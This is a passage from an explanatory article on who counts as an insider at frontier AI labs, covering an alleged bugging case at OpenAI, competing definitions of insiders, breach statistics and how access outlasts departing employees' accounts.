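# Who counts as an insider: contractors, former employees, partners and service providers

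## What makes someone an insider, and eight hard cases

In security practice, an insider is someone whom an organization already trusts with its systems, data, premises or equipment, and who therefore does not need to break in to do harm. An outside attacker has to guess a password, trick an employee into opening a malicious file, or find a flaw in internet-facing software. An insider can skip these steps, and usually knows which files matter and where they are stored. Calling someone an insider does not imply wrongdoing. Most insiders never cause a security incident, and many of those who do are merely careless, like the engineer who pastes a password into a public code repository.

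Everyone counts a salaried employee at work as an insider. There is less agreement about other people, because some security programs, breach databases and laws define insiders by their relationship to the organization, some by their access and some by their knowledge. The disagreement matters a good deal to frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because people they do not employ handle much of their work.

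### A clear case: the recorder at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device on about September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. The company determined that it had been there since about September 28. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates. He was not authorized to enter it or to join the meetings there, which often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

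ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) gives more detail on the alleged method. Alfozan repeatedly queried a productivity tool about building addresses, meeting rooms, and the rooms' capacities and calendars. After the device was found, OpenAI added a camera to the room, which recorded him coming in and checking behind the television. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* reports that the recorder was a thumb-sized circuit board that sells for $13.99. Security staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left in a printer room. He later collected the bag from lost and found and reported a credit card, some cash and two earphones missing, but did not mention the recorder.

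The case has not gone to trial. Prosecutors have charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, an offense that carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

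The espionage theory has had mixed results in court. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first held Alfozan as a flight risk, after the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his whole bail. On November 24, Tse released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. In the motion that led to the release, the defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which takes the passage from CNBC.

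Prosecutors moved the next day to have the release revoked, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing was due on December 3. Their case on the facts has also grown. Investigators say they found dozens of recordings of meetings, at least one of them involving representatives of a foreign government, along with AI-made transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Many of the recordings may contain trade secrets. That would still leave a gap, because the ordinary federal trade-secret offense requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner, and the complaint gives no purpose for the recordings. (Both of these outlets also describe footage from October 5 as showing him planting the device. On the Justice Department's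 dates OpenAI had found it days earlier, and the complaint describes the October 5 visit as a return.)

If the allegations hold, Alfozan was an insider by any definition, because OpenAI paid him, let him into the building and gave him its tools. But his job only gave him access to the corridor outside the room, not the room itself, and apparently there was little to stop him from reaching the television from there. An employee is always trusted with only part of an organization, and the harm can come from the part just beyond what they are allowed to touch.

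His exit also happened in stages. TechSpot reports that OpenAI gradually disabled his access while it investigated, then dismissed him. Employment, permission and working passwords can all end at different times, and an employer cannot choose when someone forgets what they heard.

### Access, credentials and what there is to take

Authorized access is permission from an organization to use its systems, data, premises or equipment. Permission normally has a scope, such as one database or one floor, and a duration. It differs from ability, since someone may be able to open a door without permission, or have permission but a badge that has stopped working.

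Computers and doors cannot check permission directly, so they check credentials such as passwords, badges, cryptographic keys and access tokens. A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, often so that an automated job can run overnight without anyone logging in. If an organization withdraws its permission but forgets to cancel the token, whoever holds it has residual access, which is access that still works after the right to use it has ended. A thief with a stolen password looks like an insider in the logs for the same reason, because the system checks the credential and not the person's permission.

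Privileged access, the kind an administrator has, lets a person change systems, read other people's data or grant access to others. An ordinary user who turns hostile can misuse data they could already see, while an administrator can create a new account and use it to copy data. The administrator can then delete the record of doing so, unless the organization keeps its logs where the administrator cannot alter them.

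Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are one of two assets that stand out at a frontier lab. Anyone who copies them and has enough hardware can run the model without paying for its training and without the lab's safeguards. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, though a lab can watch for and throttle network transfers of that size.

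Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models, such as which data to mix in what order, or a change to the training procedure that halves its cost. Some take up thousands of lines of code, but others can be stated in a sentence, which a researcher can memorize and take out of the building without any scanner detecting it. A recorder in a meeting room threatens these short secrets far more than the long ones.

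### What hangs on the label

Whether a scheme calls someone an insider would be a matter of vocabulary if nothing followed from it. Several practical things do.

Vetting is the first step. An employer can interview candidates, call referees and commission background checks. For a vendor's workers, it generally relies on the vendor's checks, and for the vendor's subcontractors, it relies on checks it may never see. A program that defines insiders as employees may leave these people to the procurement department, which usually asks about price and delivery.

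Monitoring depends on whose equipment a person uses. Insider-risk software covers the accounts and devices that the organization runs. It records what each account does and looks for unusual activity, such as a bulk download at three in the morning by someone who has never made one. In the recorder case, the alleged technical questions about live listening and encryption went to a chatbot through an account associated with Alfozan's spouse. An employer ordinarily cannot see activity on such an account. Nearly everything a vendor's staff do may be hidden from the organization in the same way.

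The label also affects some legal remedies more than others. Liability under US computer crime law depends on whether a person had authorization, which is hard to decide for people who once had it. Trade-secret law protects only owners who took reasonable measures to keep the secret, so it matters whether the lab bound its outside helpers to confidentiality and limited what they saw. Employees owe their employer a duty of loyalty that strangers do not. The wiretap charge against Alfozan does not depend on the label, because the statute applies to any person, including a visiting repairman or a burglar with the same recorder.

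A lab can suspend its own engineer immediately, but not a cloud provider's technician. What it can do about the technician depends on the rights it negotiated in its contract with the provider, such as the right to have someone taken off its work, inspect access logs, be told of an incident within a fixed number of hours, or approve subcontractors. The lab has to negotiate these clauses before an incident, and it won't do so for people it never considered a risk.

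The definition of an insider also affects how incidents are counted. This is its least visible consequence, and it distorts the evidence on all the others. Suppose a company suffers ten incidents in a year. Current employees caused four, a former employee one, a vendor's staff three, and strangers with stolen passwords two. An analyst who counts only current employees will report that insiders caused 40 percent of incidents. Adding the former employee makes it 50 percent, and adding the vendor's staff makes it 80. If the analyst also counts any misuse of a genuine account, the figure is 100 percent. Two published insider rates are therefore hard to compare without knowing the definition behind each.

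### The outside hands of a frontier lab

After the arrest, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. That is a natural lesson from a case about an employee, but it leaves out a large population of contractors, former employees, partners and service providers.

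Staffing firms supply people who work at the lab without being on its payroll, from software engineers and recruiters to guards, cooks and cleaners. Some need a laptop and an account. Cleaners need only a badge, but it may open more rooms than an engineer's does.

Data-labelling vendors employ or recruit workers who write example answers, rank a model's outputs and try to provoke bad behavior. Their work is used directly in training. The workers see the lab's instructions, which reveal what it is trying to teach the model, and sometimes the outputs of unreleased models.

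The computing mostly happens on other companies' property. Cloud providers rent out machines and have administrators who maintain the software that customers' programs run on. Data-center operators run the buildings, including the power, cooling, locks and cabling, and may be separate companies from the cloud providers. Chip makers supply the processors and the low-level software that controls them, and may send engineers to diagnose faults on a customer's system. A lab may rent from a cloud provider that leases space from a data-center operator that hires a maintenance company, so the worker who handles the server is three contracts away from the lab.

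Evaluators are a different sort of outsider. They test models for dangerous abilities or examine how the lab manages risk, and they need real access to do it properly. They also need independence, because an assessment is less useful to everyone else if the lab can direct the people doing it.

### Eight cases

The eight cases are people connected with one hypothetical frontier lab. None of them has done anything wrong. They differ in who pays them, what they can access, what they know and who tells them what to do.

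(A) An engineer has given notice and leaves for a competitor in two weeks. Until then she works on the training code with the same accounts and permissions she had before she resigned, and her colleagues need her to hand over her projects in good order.

(B) An employee left three months ago, and the lab closed his account that evening. But a token he once made for an automated script still gives access to a store of internal data. Nobody at the lab remembers that the token exists, and he may have forgotten it too.

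(C) A former researcher has no account, badge, laptop or files from the lab, but she remembers which training methods worked there and which expensive experiments failed. She now does similar research elsewhere.

(D) The agency contractor gets his pay from a staffing firm. He carries the lab's badge and laptop, sits with its employees and takes daily instructions from one of its managers. His contract runs for a year, and the agency may then move him to another client.

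(E) A data vendor's worker logs into the vendor's platform from another country and rates answers from a lab's unreleased model. She sees confidential material all day, though the lab has issued her nothing and she may not know which lab the work is for.

(F) The cloud administrator maintains the host machines, the physical computers on which the lab's rented virtual machines run. The lab never gave him a credential and does not know his name, but his own employer gives him privileged access to the layer beneath the lab's systems. Whether he could read the lab's data depends on encryption and on confidential computing, a hardware protection meant to keep data unreadable to the operator of the machine that processes it.

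(G) A data-center technician replaces failed drives and cables in the hall where the lab's models run. She has no account on any computer there, but she can unplug a machine, remove a part or attach one.

(H) The embedded evaluator belongs to an independent body, which pays him, and works within the lab to assess its models and practices. The lab has agreed to let him see internal material, including some that most of its staff can't see. The lab does not decide what he concludes, and part of his job is to report his findings to people outside it.

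## Definitions by affiliation, by access and by knowledge

The published schemes label the eight people at the hypothetical lab differently because their definitions differ in three ways. They can be based on affiliation, access or knowledge. Some cover only people who have access, while others also cover people who once had it. Most classify individuals, but some classify firms, which puts all of a vendor's employees in one category. Authors seldom state these choices explicitly, and the differences tend to depend on small words such as "had" and "or".

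### From a list of affiliations to a test of access

*Combating the Insider Threat* (2014), from the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on an older definition from CERT, a Carnegie Mellon University program that has worked on insider threats since 2001. Under that definition, an insider threat can come from staff, contractors or any "other business partner", past or present, if they were given permission to use a network, system or data and intentionally misused it. To count as an insider, a person must therefore have, or have had, both an affiliation with the organization and access.

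The affiliation test excluded few people, because "other business partner" can cover almost anyone an organization deals with. CERT later dropped it. BMC, a software company, dates the change to March 2017 and reports that CERT wanted one concise definition for government and industry that covered accidental and malicious acts, and physical and digital harm. *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (Theis, 2020) defines the threat as the possibility that someone who "has or had authorized access" to any of an organization's assets will use that access in a way that harms it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) uses the same wording. Assets include people and facilities, so a cleaner with a badge but no computer account now counts as an insider.

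The new wording also requires the harm to come from people using "their access", which narrows the definition again, because a leaver whose accounts are closed has no access left to use. CERT's text allows two readings of the word "had". The strict one adds only leavers who still have access and those who took something before they left. The looser one also adds people who use what they learned through their former access.

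The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a US industry group, avoided this difficulty. Its subcommittee of government and industry representatives had found that most existing definitions left out some aspect of the threat, and that several industries blamed those definitions for slowing their insider threat programs. INSA's (2015) definition covers a person who "has, or once had, authorized access" and who commits either a harmful act that violates law or policy or a destructive act. The act need not involve that access, so a retired engineer who breaks a confidentiality agreement by disclosing information from memory would fit. Congress used the same "has, or once had" phrase in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017, for people with access to the Department of Defense's resources.

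### Adding knowledge

Two government agencies go further and treat knowledge alone as enough to make someone an insider. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources". Its examples include badge holders such as vendors, custodians and repair workers, as well as people who develop the organization's products or know its costs, weaknesses and plans.

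The UK's National Protective Security Authority adopted almost the same words in May 2023. Its previous definition covered only people who exploited their legitimate access or intended to, so an honest employee was not an insider. The authority's data collection study, published in 2009 and 2013, used that older definition, so its findings are about wrongdoers. The authority says it wanted separate words for everyone in a position to do harm and for the few who are likely to do it (NPSA, 2023). It also reviewed the literature and found that most definitions are based on access and leave out malice.

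Knowledge is a very broad basis for counting someone as an insider, and the grammar of the definition can make it broader. If "authorized" applies only to "access", a customer who has worked out a company's pricing is an insider, and so is a journalist with good sources. If it also applies to "knowledge", the organization must have allowed the person to learn the information. The second, narrower reading is surely intended, because CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* refers to people who have been "granted access, understanding, or privilege", which implies that someone gave them permission.

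Both agencies sometimes leave out knowledge and refer only to access. CISA's second definition, written for its own department, covers only harm done through authorized access. In NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, the trainer describes an insider as someone able to cause damage "because of the access they have", moments before giving the official definition, which includes knowledge.

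### The federal program's present tense

The National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) helps US agencies build their insider threat programs. Its *Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (2016) uses a narrower definition of an insider, "any person with authorized access to an organization's resources". This excludes people who only had access in the past or who only have knowledge of the organization. A former employee whose password still works is therefore not an insider, because their authorization ended with the job.

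Yet the task force warns in the same guide that an insider can do as much damage in the one to three months after leaving as in the time before, and that people who took nothing with them still have a lot of knowledge. That is sound advice, but it applies the word "insider" to someone the definition leaves out. One of the guide's opening examples has the same problem. A retired research scientist recruited former colleagues, who were still employed, to steal trade secrets, and the definition covers only the colleagues.

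### VERIS and its note on former employees

Analysts use VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, to record incidents in a standard form after they happen, so that they can add up reports from many organizations. VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) places each known person or group behind an incident under one of three headings. Internal actors are full-time employees, independent contractors, interns and other staff. Partners are third parties in a business relationship with the victim, such as suppliers, hosting providers and outsourced IT support. External actors are everyone else, with examples that include former employees, criminal gangs and governments. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the annual study built on VERIS, describes the three groups in nearly the same words.

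VERIS classifies people by their affiliation on the day of the incident. According to the coding notes in its *Actor Variables* (2014), the analyst should choose the external variety "Former employee" if an employee "resigned or was let go before the incident". Someone who has resigned but is still working out her notice probably counts as internal, though a literal reading could exclude her, because the form for internal actors has a field for recent job changes that includes the option "Recently resigned".

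There is something like an exception: "If the former employee uses their still-active account, that falls under Misuse." Misuse is the schema's category for abusing entrusted resources or privileges, and VERIS's *Threat Actions* restricts it to parties the organization trusts to some degree, such as insiders and partners. The record should still show an external actor who committed Misuse, because analysts record actions separately from actors, and the instruction just before the exception is to choose the external variety "instead of an insider".

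Classifying a former employee whose password still works as an external actor is awkward, because VERIS describes external actors as people who typically have no trust or privilege. The full label for the variety, "Former employee (no longer had access)", is also plainly wrong for this person. The classification makes more sense if the actor field depends on who the person is now and the action field depends on how the person got the access. The action is Misuse if the organization granted the access and Hacking if the person obtained it illegitimately. The former employee's action is therefore Misuse, because the employer granted the password, though it never meant him to keep it.

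### People, firms and machines

VERIS also differs from the other schemes in its unit, because an internal actor is a person but a partner is usually a firm. If a hosting company's night-shift technician steals a customer's data, the customer's incident record shows a partner and need not identify the technician. This suits victims, who may know which vendor an attack came from without learning which employee was responsible. CERT's older phrase "business partner" could mean a firm or a person, but its newer term "individual" covers only people.

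The US government uses both units in its dealings with firms that do classified work. In *ISL 2026-01* (2026), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency reminded these firms that they must run their own insider threat programs, with a senior official in charge. The firm is an outside party that the government inspects, and its employees are the insiders it has to watch. An engineer at such a firm who leaks a classified design is an insider to her employer. Under the task force's definition, she is also an insider to the agency that owns the design, because she had permission to see it.

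Some practitioners would extend the definition of an insider beyond people. Rex Booth, chief information security officer of the identity-security company SailPoint, wants to include "machine accounts or AI agents operating within the enterprise", according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). CISA did not do this when it revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide in September 2026. All the protective definitions above refer to a person or an individual, so they do not cover the forgotten token, which could let a script keep copying data every night with no current employee responsible for it.

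### The eight cases

A "yes" in the table means harm done by the person would count as insider harm. The VERIS column gives the heading under which an analyst would record the person.

| Case | CERT, older | CERT, newer | INSA | CISA and NPSA | NITTF | VERIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Engineer serving notice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Internal |
| B. Leaver with a live token | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | External |
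| C. Former researcher, knowledge only | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | External |
| D. Agency contractor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Internal |
| E. Data vendor's worker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partner |
| F. Cloud administrator | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partner |
| G. Data-center technician | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partner |
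| H. Embedded evaluator | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Only the engineer serving notice (A) and the agency contractor (D) are insiders under every definition, and the contractor's status under VERIS depends on interpretation. He is employed by a staffing firm, which is a supplier, so an analyst reading VERIS literally could record him as a partner. "Other staff" describes him better, since he does a staff member's job under a staff manager. None of these definitions uses who directs a person's work as a criterion, though doing so would settle his case.

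The definitions disagree about the leaver whose token still works (B) because he had permission and lost it. Those that include anyone who "had" permission cover him, and the task force's definition does not. The lab ended his right to its data when it closed his account. One could object that an organization hasn't withdrawn permission until it cancels the token, but the token only leaves him able to use the data, not permitted to.

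The case of the former researcher (C) raises the questions of whether past access counts and whether knowledge counts. CISA and NPSA treat her as an insider both for the access she had and for the knowledge she still has. INSA's definition covers her if she breaks a law or policy by using that knowledge. Whether CERT's wordings cover her depends on whether drawing on memory counts as using or misusing access. IBM's *What are insider threats?* applies a looser test, counting disgruntled former employees as malicious insiders if their credentials "have not been retired". That would exclude her but include the leaver with the token if he turned hostile.

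The schemes agree on the facts about the data vendor's worker (E) but classify her differently. The lab has allowed the vendor to show her answers from the lab's model, so she has authorized access. VERIS counts her employer as a partner, and partners are also trusted to some degree. CERT includes trusted business partners as a category within its insider cases.

All the access definitions assume that an organization grants access to things it owns. This assumption is hard to apply to the cloud administrator (F) and the data-center technician (G). The administrator's employer gave him access to its own machines, which run the lab's work. The lab arguably authorized this access when it signed the contract, but it could reply that it agreed to maintenance, not to anyone reading its data. CISA comes closest to an answer with its category of third-party threats, typically contractors or vendors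 with "some level of access to facilities, systems, networks, or people", but it does not specify who must have granted that access. The technician fits CERT's older wording worst, because it covers only access to networks, systems and data, and she has no account on any computer in the hall.

VERIS classifies both more easily because it names hosting providers as partners. The technician's case is slightly less certain if her employer leases space to the cloud provider and has no contract with the lab. But VERIS defines external actors as those outside the organization "and its network of partners", and her employer, as a partner's landlord, probably belongs to that network.

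The embedded evaluator (H) easily counts as an insider under an access test, since the lab has let him in. He is harder to classify by affiliation. The lab does not employ him, and it may not be buying a service from the body that does, so "business partner" fits poorly. VERIS includes "auditor" in its lists of both internal and external varieties, and a body with a standing agreement could also pass as a partner. An analyst could therefore defend any of the three headings, and two analysts might well choose differently.

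### One live password

To see how these choices affect statistics, suppose a support engineer leaves a software company on March 1. The company takes back his laptop, but nobody disables his password to the customer database. On April 12 he logs in from home and copies the records of 5,000 customers to use in his new job.

This is an insider incident under the definitions of CERT, INSA, CISA and NPSA, but not under the task force's. A VERIS analyst records an external actor and Misuse. The administrator who forgot to disable the password is not recorded as an actor, because VERIS leaves out people whose only part in a breach was a contributory error.

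Suppose also that the company's trade association logs 20 breaches that year. Current staff caused three, strangers caused 16, and the engineer caused one. Counting him as an insider raises the insider share by a third, from 15 percent under VERIS to 20 percent under the definitions that include "had".

The engineer also affects a second statistic, the number of Misuse breaches. Suppose two of the three staff breaches were emails sent to the wrong address and the third was deliberate theft. The association then has three internal breaches but two Misuse breaches, the theft and the engineer's download. An analyst who uses the internal share to measure insider wrongdoing counts two innocent mistakes and leaves out the engineer, while one who uses the Misuse figure counts the engineer and leaves out the mistakes.

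The rule on former employees may hardly matter in a large dataset. Verizon recorded 766 breaches under the pattern Privilege Misuse, and lists the actors as 100 percent internal, 1 percent external and 1 percent multiple. At most about four of those breaches can have lacked an internal actor, or the internal figure would not round to 100. More than 220 breaches would have to be reclassified to change Verizon's overall internal share by one percentage point. Unless analysts are recording many such leavers under other headings, the rule accounts for very little of Verizon's low insider numbers.

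They may be doing so, because a login looks the same whoever types the password. At one US state government organization, documents turned up for sale on the dark web, and investigators traced them to a former employee's account that was still active. CISA and a partner organization assessed that an unidentified attacker had probably used the account, apparently without the former employee's involvement. If the attacker was a stranger, he would be an outsider under every scheme, though the organization had made the same mistake as the software company.

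### What Verizon's shares measure

Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Of these, 88 percent involved external actors and 12 percent involved internal actors, with the internal share down from 18 percent the year before. Verizon gives no overall figure for partners, saying only that breaches involving partners or multiple actors were relatively uncommon.

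Most breaches attributed to internal actors are not wrongdoing in the ordinary sense. Verizon counted 1,750 breaches caused by errors such as misdirected mail, more than twice the number in Privilege Misuse. Even within Privilege Misuse, the most common motive was convenience, at 60 percent. A typical case is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Errors also help explain the large differences between industries in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). Internal actors account for 44 percent of breaches in public administration and 1 percent in retail. Public agencies send a lot of mail, and some of it is misdirected.

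The share also varies a lot from year to year. ASIS's *Verizon DBIR Compromised* gives 20 percent for the 2023 report and 35 percent for 2024, when 73 percent of the internal breaches were errors. The rise to 35 percent and the fall to 12 within two years probably reflect who supplied the data more than how employees behaved. For the 2026 edition, Verizon added contributors and collected more cases in bulk from public extortion campaigns and ransomware groups. Each added ransomware case from an outside gang lowers the internal percentage, even if insiders do as much harm as before.

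A much larger number in the same report invites misreading. Third parties were involved in 48 percent of breaches, up from 30 percent, and a reader worried about vendors' staff might take this as the partner share that Verizon does not print. It measures something else. The actor categories record who caused a breach, while the third-party metric records whether another company's product, systems or connections were part of the route. Verizon combines three situations in it:

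- An attacker exploits a flaw in a vendor's software, or a back door planted in it, on the victim's own systems.
- A vendor hosts the victim's data, and the attacker breaks into the vendor or uses the victim's account there.
- A vendor has a connection to the victim's systems, or credentials for them, and the attacker gets in that way.

None of these requires deliberate wrongdoing by anyone at the vendor, and the first doesn't require anyone there to have had access to the victim's systems. Verizon's example is the Salesloft Drift campaign. Attackers obtained access tokens from Drift, an add-on for the Salesforce customer database, and used them to take customers' data out of Salesforce. Two vendors were involved, but the attackers were outsiders. Under VERIS, a partner counts as an actor only if it initiates the incident, so a partner that an attacker merely passes through does not count.

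The two measures can differ widely. In breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, Verizon reports external actors in 100 percent of cases and third-party involvement in 55 percent. The 48 percent figure is good evidence that suppliers widen an organization's exposure, but it does not show how often suppliers' employees turn against a customer.

### Why a database and a protective program differ

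Much of the disagreement arises because people use these definitions for different purposes. Verizon describes VERIS as a framework for the "consistent, unequivocal collection of security incident details", and almost a hundred contributors supply its data. If some classified former employees as internal and others as external, or counted one person under both headings, the totals would be unreliable. Employment on the day of the incident is a good sorting rule because a victim can usually look it up. An analyst with only a two-page incident summary cannot determine what a person knew, so knowledge is a poor sorting rule.

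A protective program acts before an incident, so omissions from its definition of an insider are a greater risk than overlap. If the definition leaves out people who have left but still have a working access token, no one may be responsible for finding that token. Overlap does no harm, because a security team can review a vendor's worker as both an insider and a supplier risk without distorting any count. INSA argued for an inclusive definition on these grounds, and NPSA makes a similar argument with its slogan that "if you have people, you have risk".

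However, an organization that took CISA's examples literally would count everyone who had ever learned its prices or plans as an insider. It would have neither the ability nor the right to monitor most of them. The label would also become less useful to a security team deciding what to do next as it covered more people.

The duties attached to the federal program's definition help explain why it uses the present tense. Under the defense agency's letter, a firm must train every cleared employee before giving them access to classified information, and again each year. A firm cannot require this of a retired employee, so a definition that triggers such duties has to stop roughly where the organization's authority over people stops. The task force's advice on departures deals separately with people who leave.

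An organization that keeps its own incident records does not have to choose between these purposes. VERIS classifies former employees as external but gives them their own label within that category, so anyone with the underlying records can reclassify them as insiders and recalculate the percentage. Readers who see only the headline percentage cannot tell who was counted as an insider.

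## Departing employees: the exit window and access left behind

A departure has at least five dates: the employee decides to leave, tells the employer, works a last day, loses the main account, and later loses the last working credential. In a dismissal, the employer makes the decision, and the notice and last day may fall in the same minute. VERIS and the federal task force change a person's status when the job ends. The harm depends more on the other dates, because people tend to copy files once they have decided to leave, and they can get back in only if a credential still works.

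The exit window is the period of weeks before and after a departure in which a leaver may take or damage data. It can open well before anyone gives notice. *Insider Threat Study* (Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore, 2008) describes a sales representative who accepted a job elsewhere and told his supervisor that he had turned it down. He spent a month forwarding more than 100 confidential emails to his home computer, some containing passwords to parts of the network he did not normally see. He then wiped his hard drive and resigned, so monitoring that began when he gave notice would have started after the forwarding had ended.

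A former employee's access can also last a long time. In another of their cases, a network administrator left for a better-paid job and kept his email account, as company policy allowed. He used it to crash the mail server. The company asked him to help restore the server, and while there he attached a modem that let him back in later. He read executives' email, told staff about each other's raises and passed bid information to competitors. The company estimated its damages at more than $7 million and went out of business.

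These two cases need different defenses. The salesman mostly used access he still had a right to, so closing his accounts on his last day would not have stopped him. The administrator did his damage after he left, and the company could have prevented much of it by closing one account.

### What the Secret Service and CERT counted

The best-known figures on employees who leave come from a project that the US Secret Service and CERT began in 2002. Researchers searched news reports, court databases and Secret Service files for insider incidents in American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002, and found 149. They traced each incident back from the harm it caused, using police and court records and interviews with investigators, company representatives and a few of the insiders.

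The project's 2005 sabotage report, by Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, covers 49 incidents in which the insider's main aim was to harm the organization or a particular person. Former employees and contractors made up 59 percent of the insiders. Employers had fired 48 percent of this group, and 38 percent had resigned. Fewer than half of all the insiders still had authorized access when they attacked.

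The 2008 report by Kowalski and colleagues covers 52 incidents in information technology and telecommunications, committed by 57 people. Thirty of the incidents involved sabotage and 20 involved theft of intellectual property, with some overlap. Former employees and contractors made up 47 percent of the insiders, or about 27 people. More of them had resigned (41 percent) than had been fired (37 percent), so a company that took precautions only with people it fired would have missed many of them. The two reports are not independent evidence, because the project's four reports cover 160 incidents but draw on 149 cases, so some cases must appear more than once.

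In the 2008 figures, the insider had authorized access at the time in half the incidents. In 23 percent, or about 12 incidents, the insider's job had ended but the employer had never disabled their access. In 29 percent, or about 15 incidents, the employer had disabled the insider's access, but they got in anyway.

People whose accounts had been closed appear to have got in through other accounts. In 38 percent of cases, insiders compromised an account, mostly by using someone else's username and password and sometimes by creating an unauthorized account. Nearly a quarter of the insiders used shared accounts, such as an administrator login that a whole team knows. Former employees made up 88 percent of those who attacked by remote access, as one would expect of people who no longer worked on site.

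An employer cannot tell from this how likely a leaver is to attack, because the researchers started from known incidents and had no count of the leavers who did nothing. If the sector had a million departures over those seven years, the 27 known attackers would represent one in 37,000. Even if nine out of ten attackers escaped notice, the rate would be one in 3,700.

The mix of cases is probably skewed too. Victims called in law enforcement in 94 percent of the incidents, and 90 percent of the insiders faced criminal charges. An employer can quietly dismiss a current employee who misbehaves but not someone who has already left, so leavers' cases may be more likely to reach the police. Sabotage is also easier to notice than copying. In 86 percent of the incidents, the victim detected the harm only after a system failed or behaved oddly, and copying a file causes neither. Most of the organizations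 were small, with 62 percent employing 500 people or fewer, and the cases predate most of today's cloud services.

### Theft before the last day

In 2011, CERT researchers Hanley and Montelibano wrote that many insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. They proposed an automated search that runs when an administrator disables an account and lists the large emails the account sent outside the company in the previous 30 days.

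Kowalski and colleagues' case histories fit the pattern. One company usually made people leave as soon as they resigned, but let an employee who got on well with the owner stay two more weeks. He moved proprietary files to an open storage area on a company server and was downloading them at home when his supervisor noticed the transfer and stopped it. In another case, a product developer stayed late two days before resigning to join a competitor. He downloaded hundreds of files from projects he did not work on, copied them to CDs and deleted them from his computer. His employer discovered this only after he had left, from the number of deletions in the computer's logs.

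An obvious reason for the clustering is that a person who has accepted another job has a use for the files and little time left to get them. But the 30-day pattern covers only thefts that someone found, so some of the clustering may come from how employers look. Many check an employee's activity only when the employee leaves, and may check only the last few weeks. A theft from two years earlier is less likely to turn up, particularly if the company has since deleted its logs.

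### How access outlasts an account

Most organizations keep a central directory of accounts. Disabling a departing employee's entry there stops new logins to the systems that check it, but several kinds of access continue.

Open sessions cause trouble soonest. A service usually checks a password once, then gives the browser or program a token to present with each later request. Many services accept that token until it expires, without checking the directory to see whether the account is still active. An access token might last an hour, while a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens, can last for months. If an administrator disables an account at five o'clock but doesn't revoke its tokens, the owner may therefore still have access until six, or much later.

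Closing a departing employee's account doesn't stop them from using passwords the team shares, such as the one for its administrator login. Somebody has to change that password and tell everyone who still needs it, and busy teams put this off.

Service accounts are accounts that programs use. An engineer may create one to run a nightly backup and keep a copy of its key. Personnel records do not list the account, so nobody thinks of it when the engineer resigns, as in case (B).

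Programmers also sometimes write keys directly into source code. Only cancelling such a key makes it useless, because version-control software keeps every earlier version of a file, and anyone with an old copy of the code can still read the key after the line is deleted.

Personal devices can store work data as well as provide access to it. A phone that has synchronized a work mailbox keeps the downloaded messages after the account closes. The employer can erase them remotely only if the employee enrolled the phone in the employer's management software, and the erasure happens only when the phone next connects.

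Accounts at outside providers are easy to miss when an employee leaves. A lab's staff may use other companies' services for cloud computing, data labelling, code hosting and chat. Closing the employee's main account blocks new logins to services that rely on the lab's central login, but it doesn't stop her from logging in to a service where she registered with a separate password, or from opening a folder that a colleague shared with her personal email address.

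People can build up access they don't need without leaving an organization. In one of Kowalski and colleagues' cases, a payroll employee moved to a post that did not require access to payroll accounts, but nobody removed her access. She used it to give an associate confidential details of 1,500 coworkers, which he used to commit more than 100 identity thefts.

Government audits are a better guide than security vendors' surveys to how often organizations are late in removing access, because auditors can inspect the accounts themselves and have no product to sell. In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department's Citizenship and Immigration Services agency did not consistently remove staff members' access when they left. In 2023 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that more than 6,000 active accounts were open to attack because the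 department had not disabled unused accounts on time or enforced its password age limits. That figure includes the accounts of current staff, but an organization that overlooks idle accounts will probably also overlook the accounts of people who have left.

### The order of a sound exit

Kowalski and colleagues recommend that employers adopt formal procedures for disabling both physical and electronic access whenever someone resigns or loses their job. The order of the steps matters, since some kinds of access do damage faster than others and some are slow to close safely. For a dismissal, a sensible order is:

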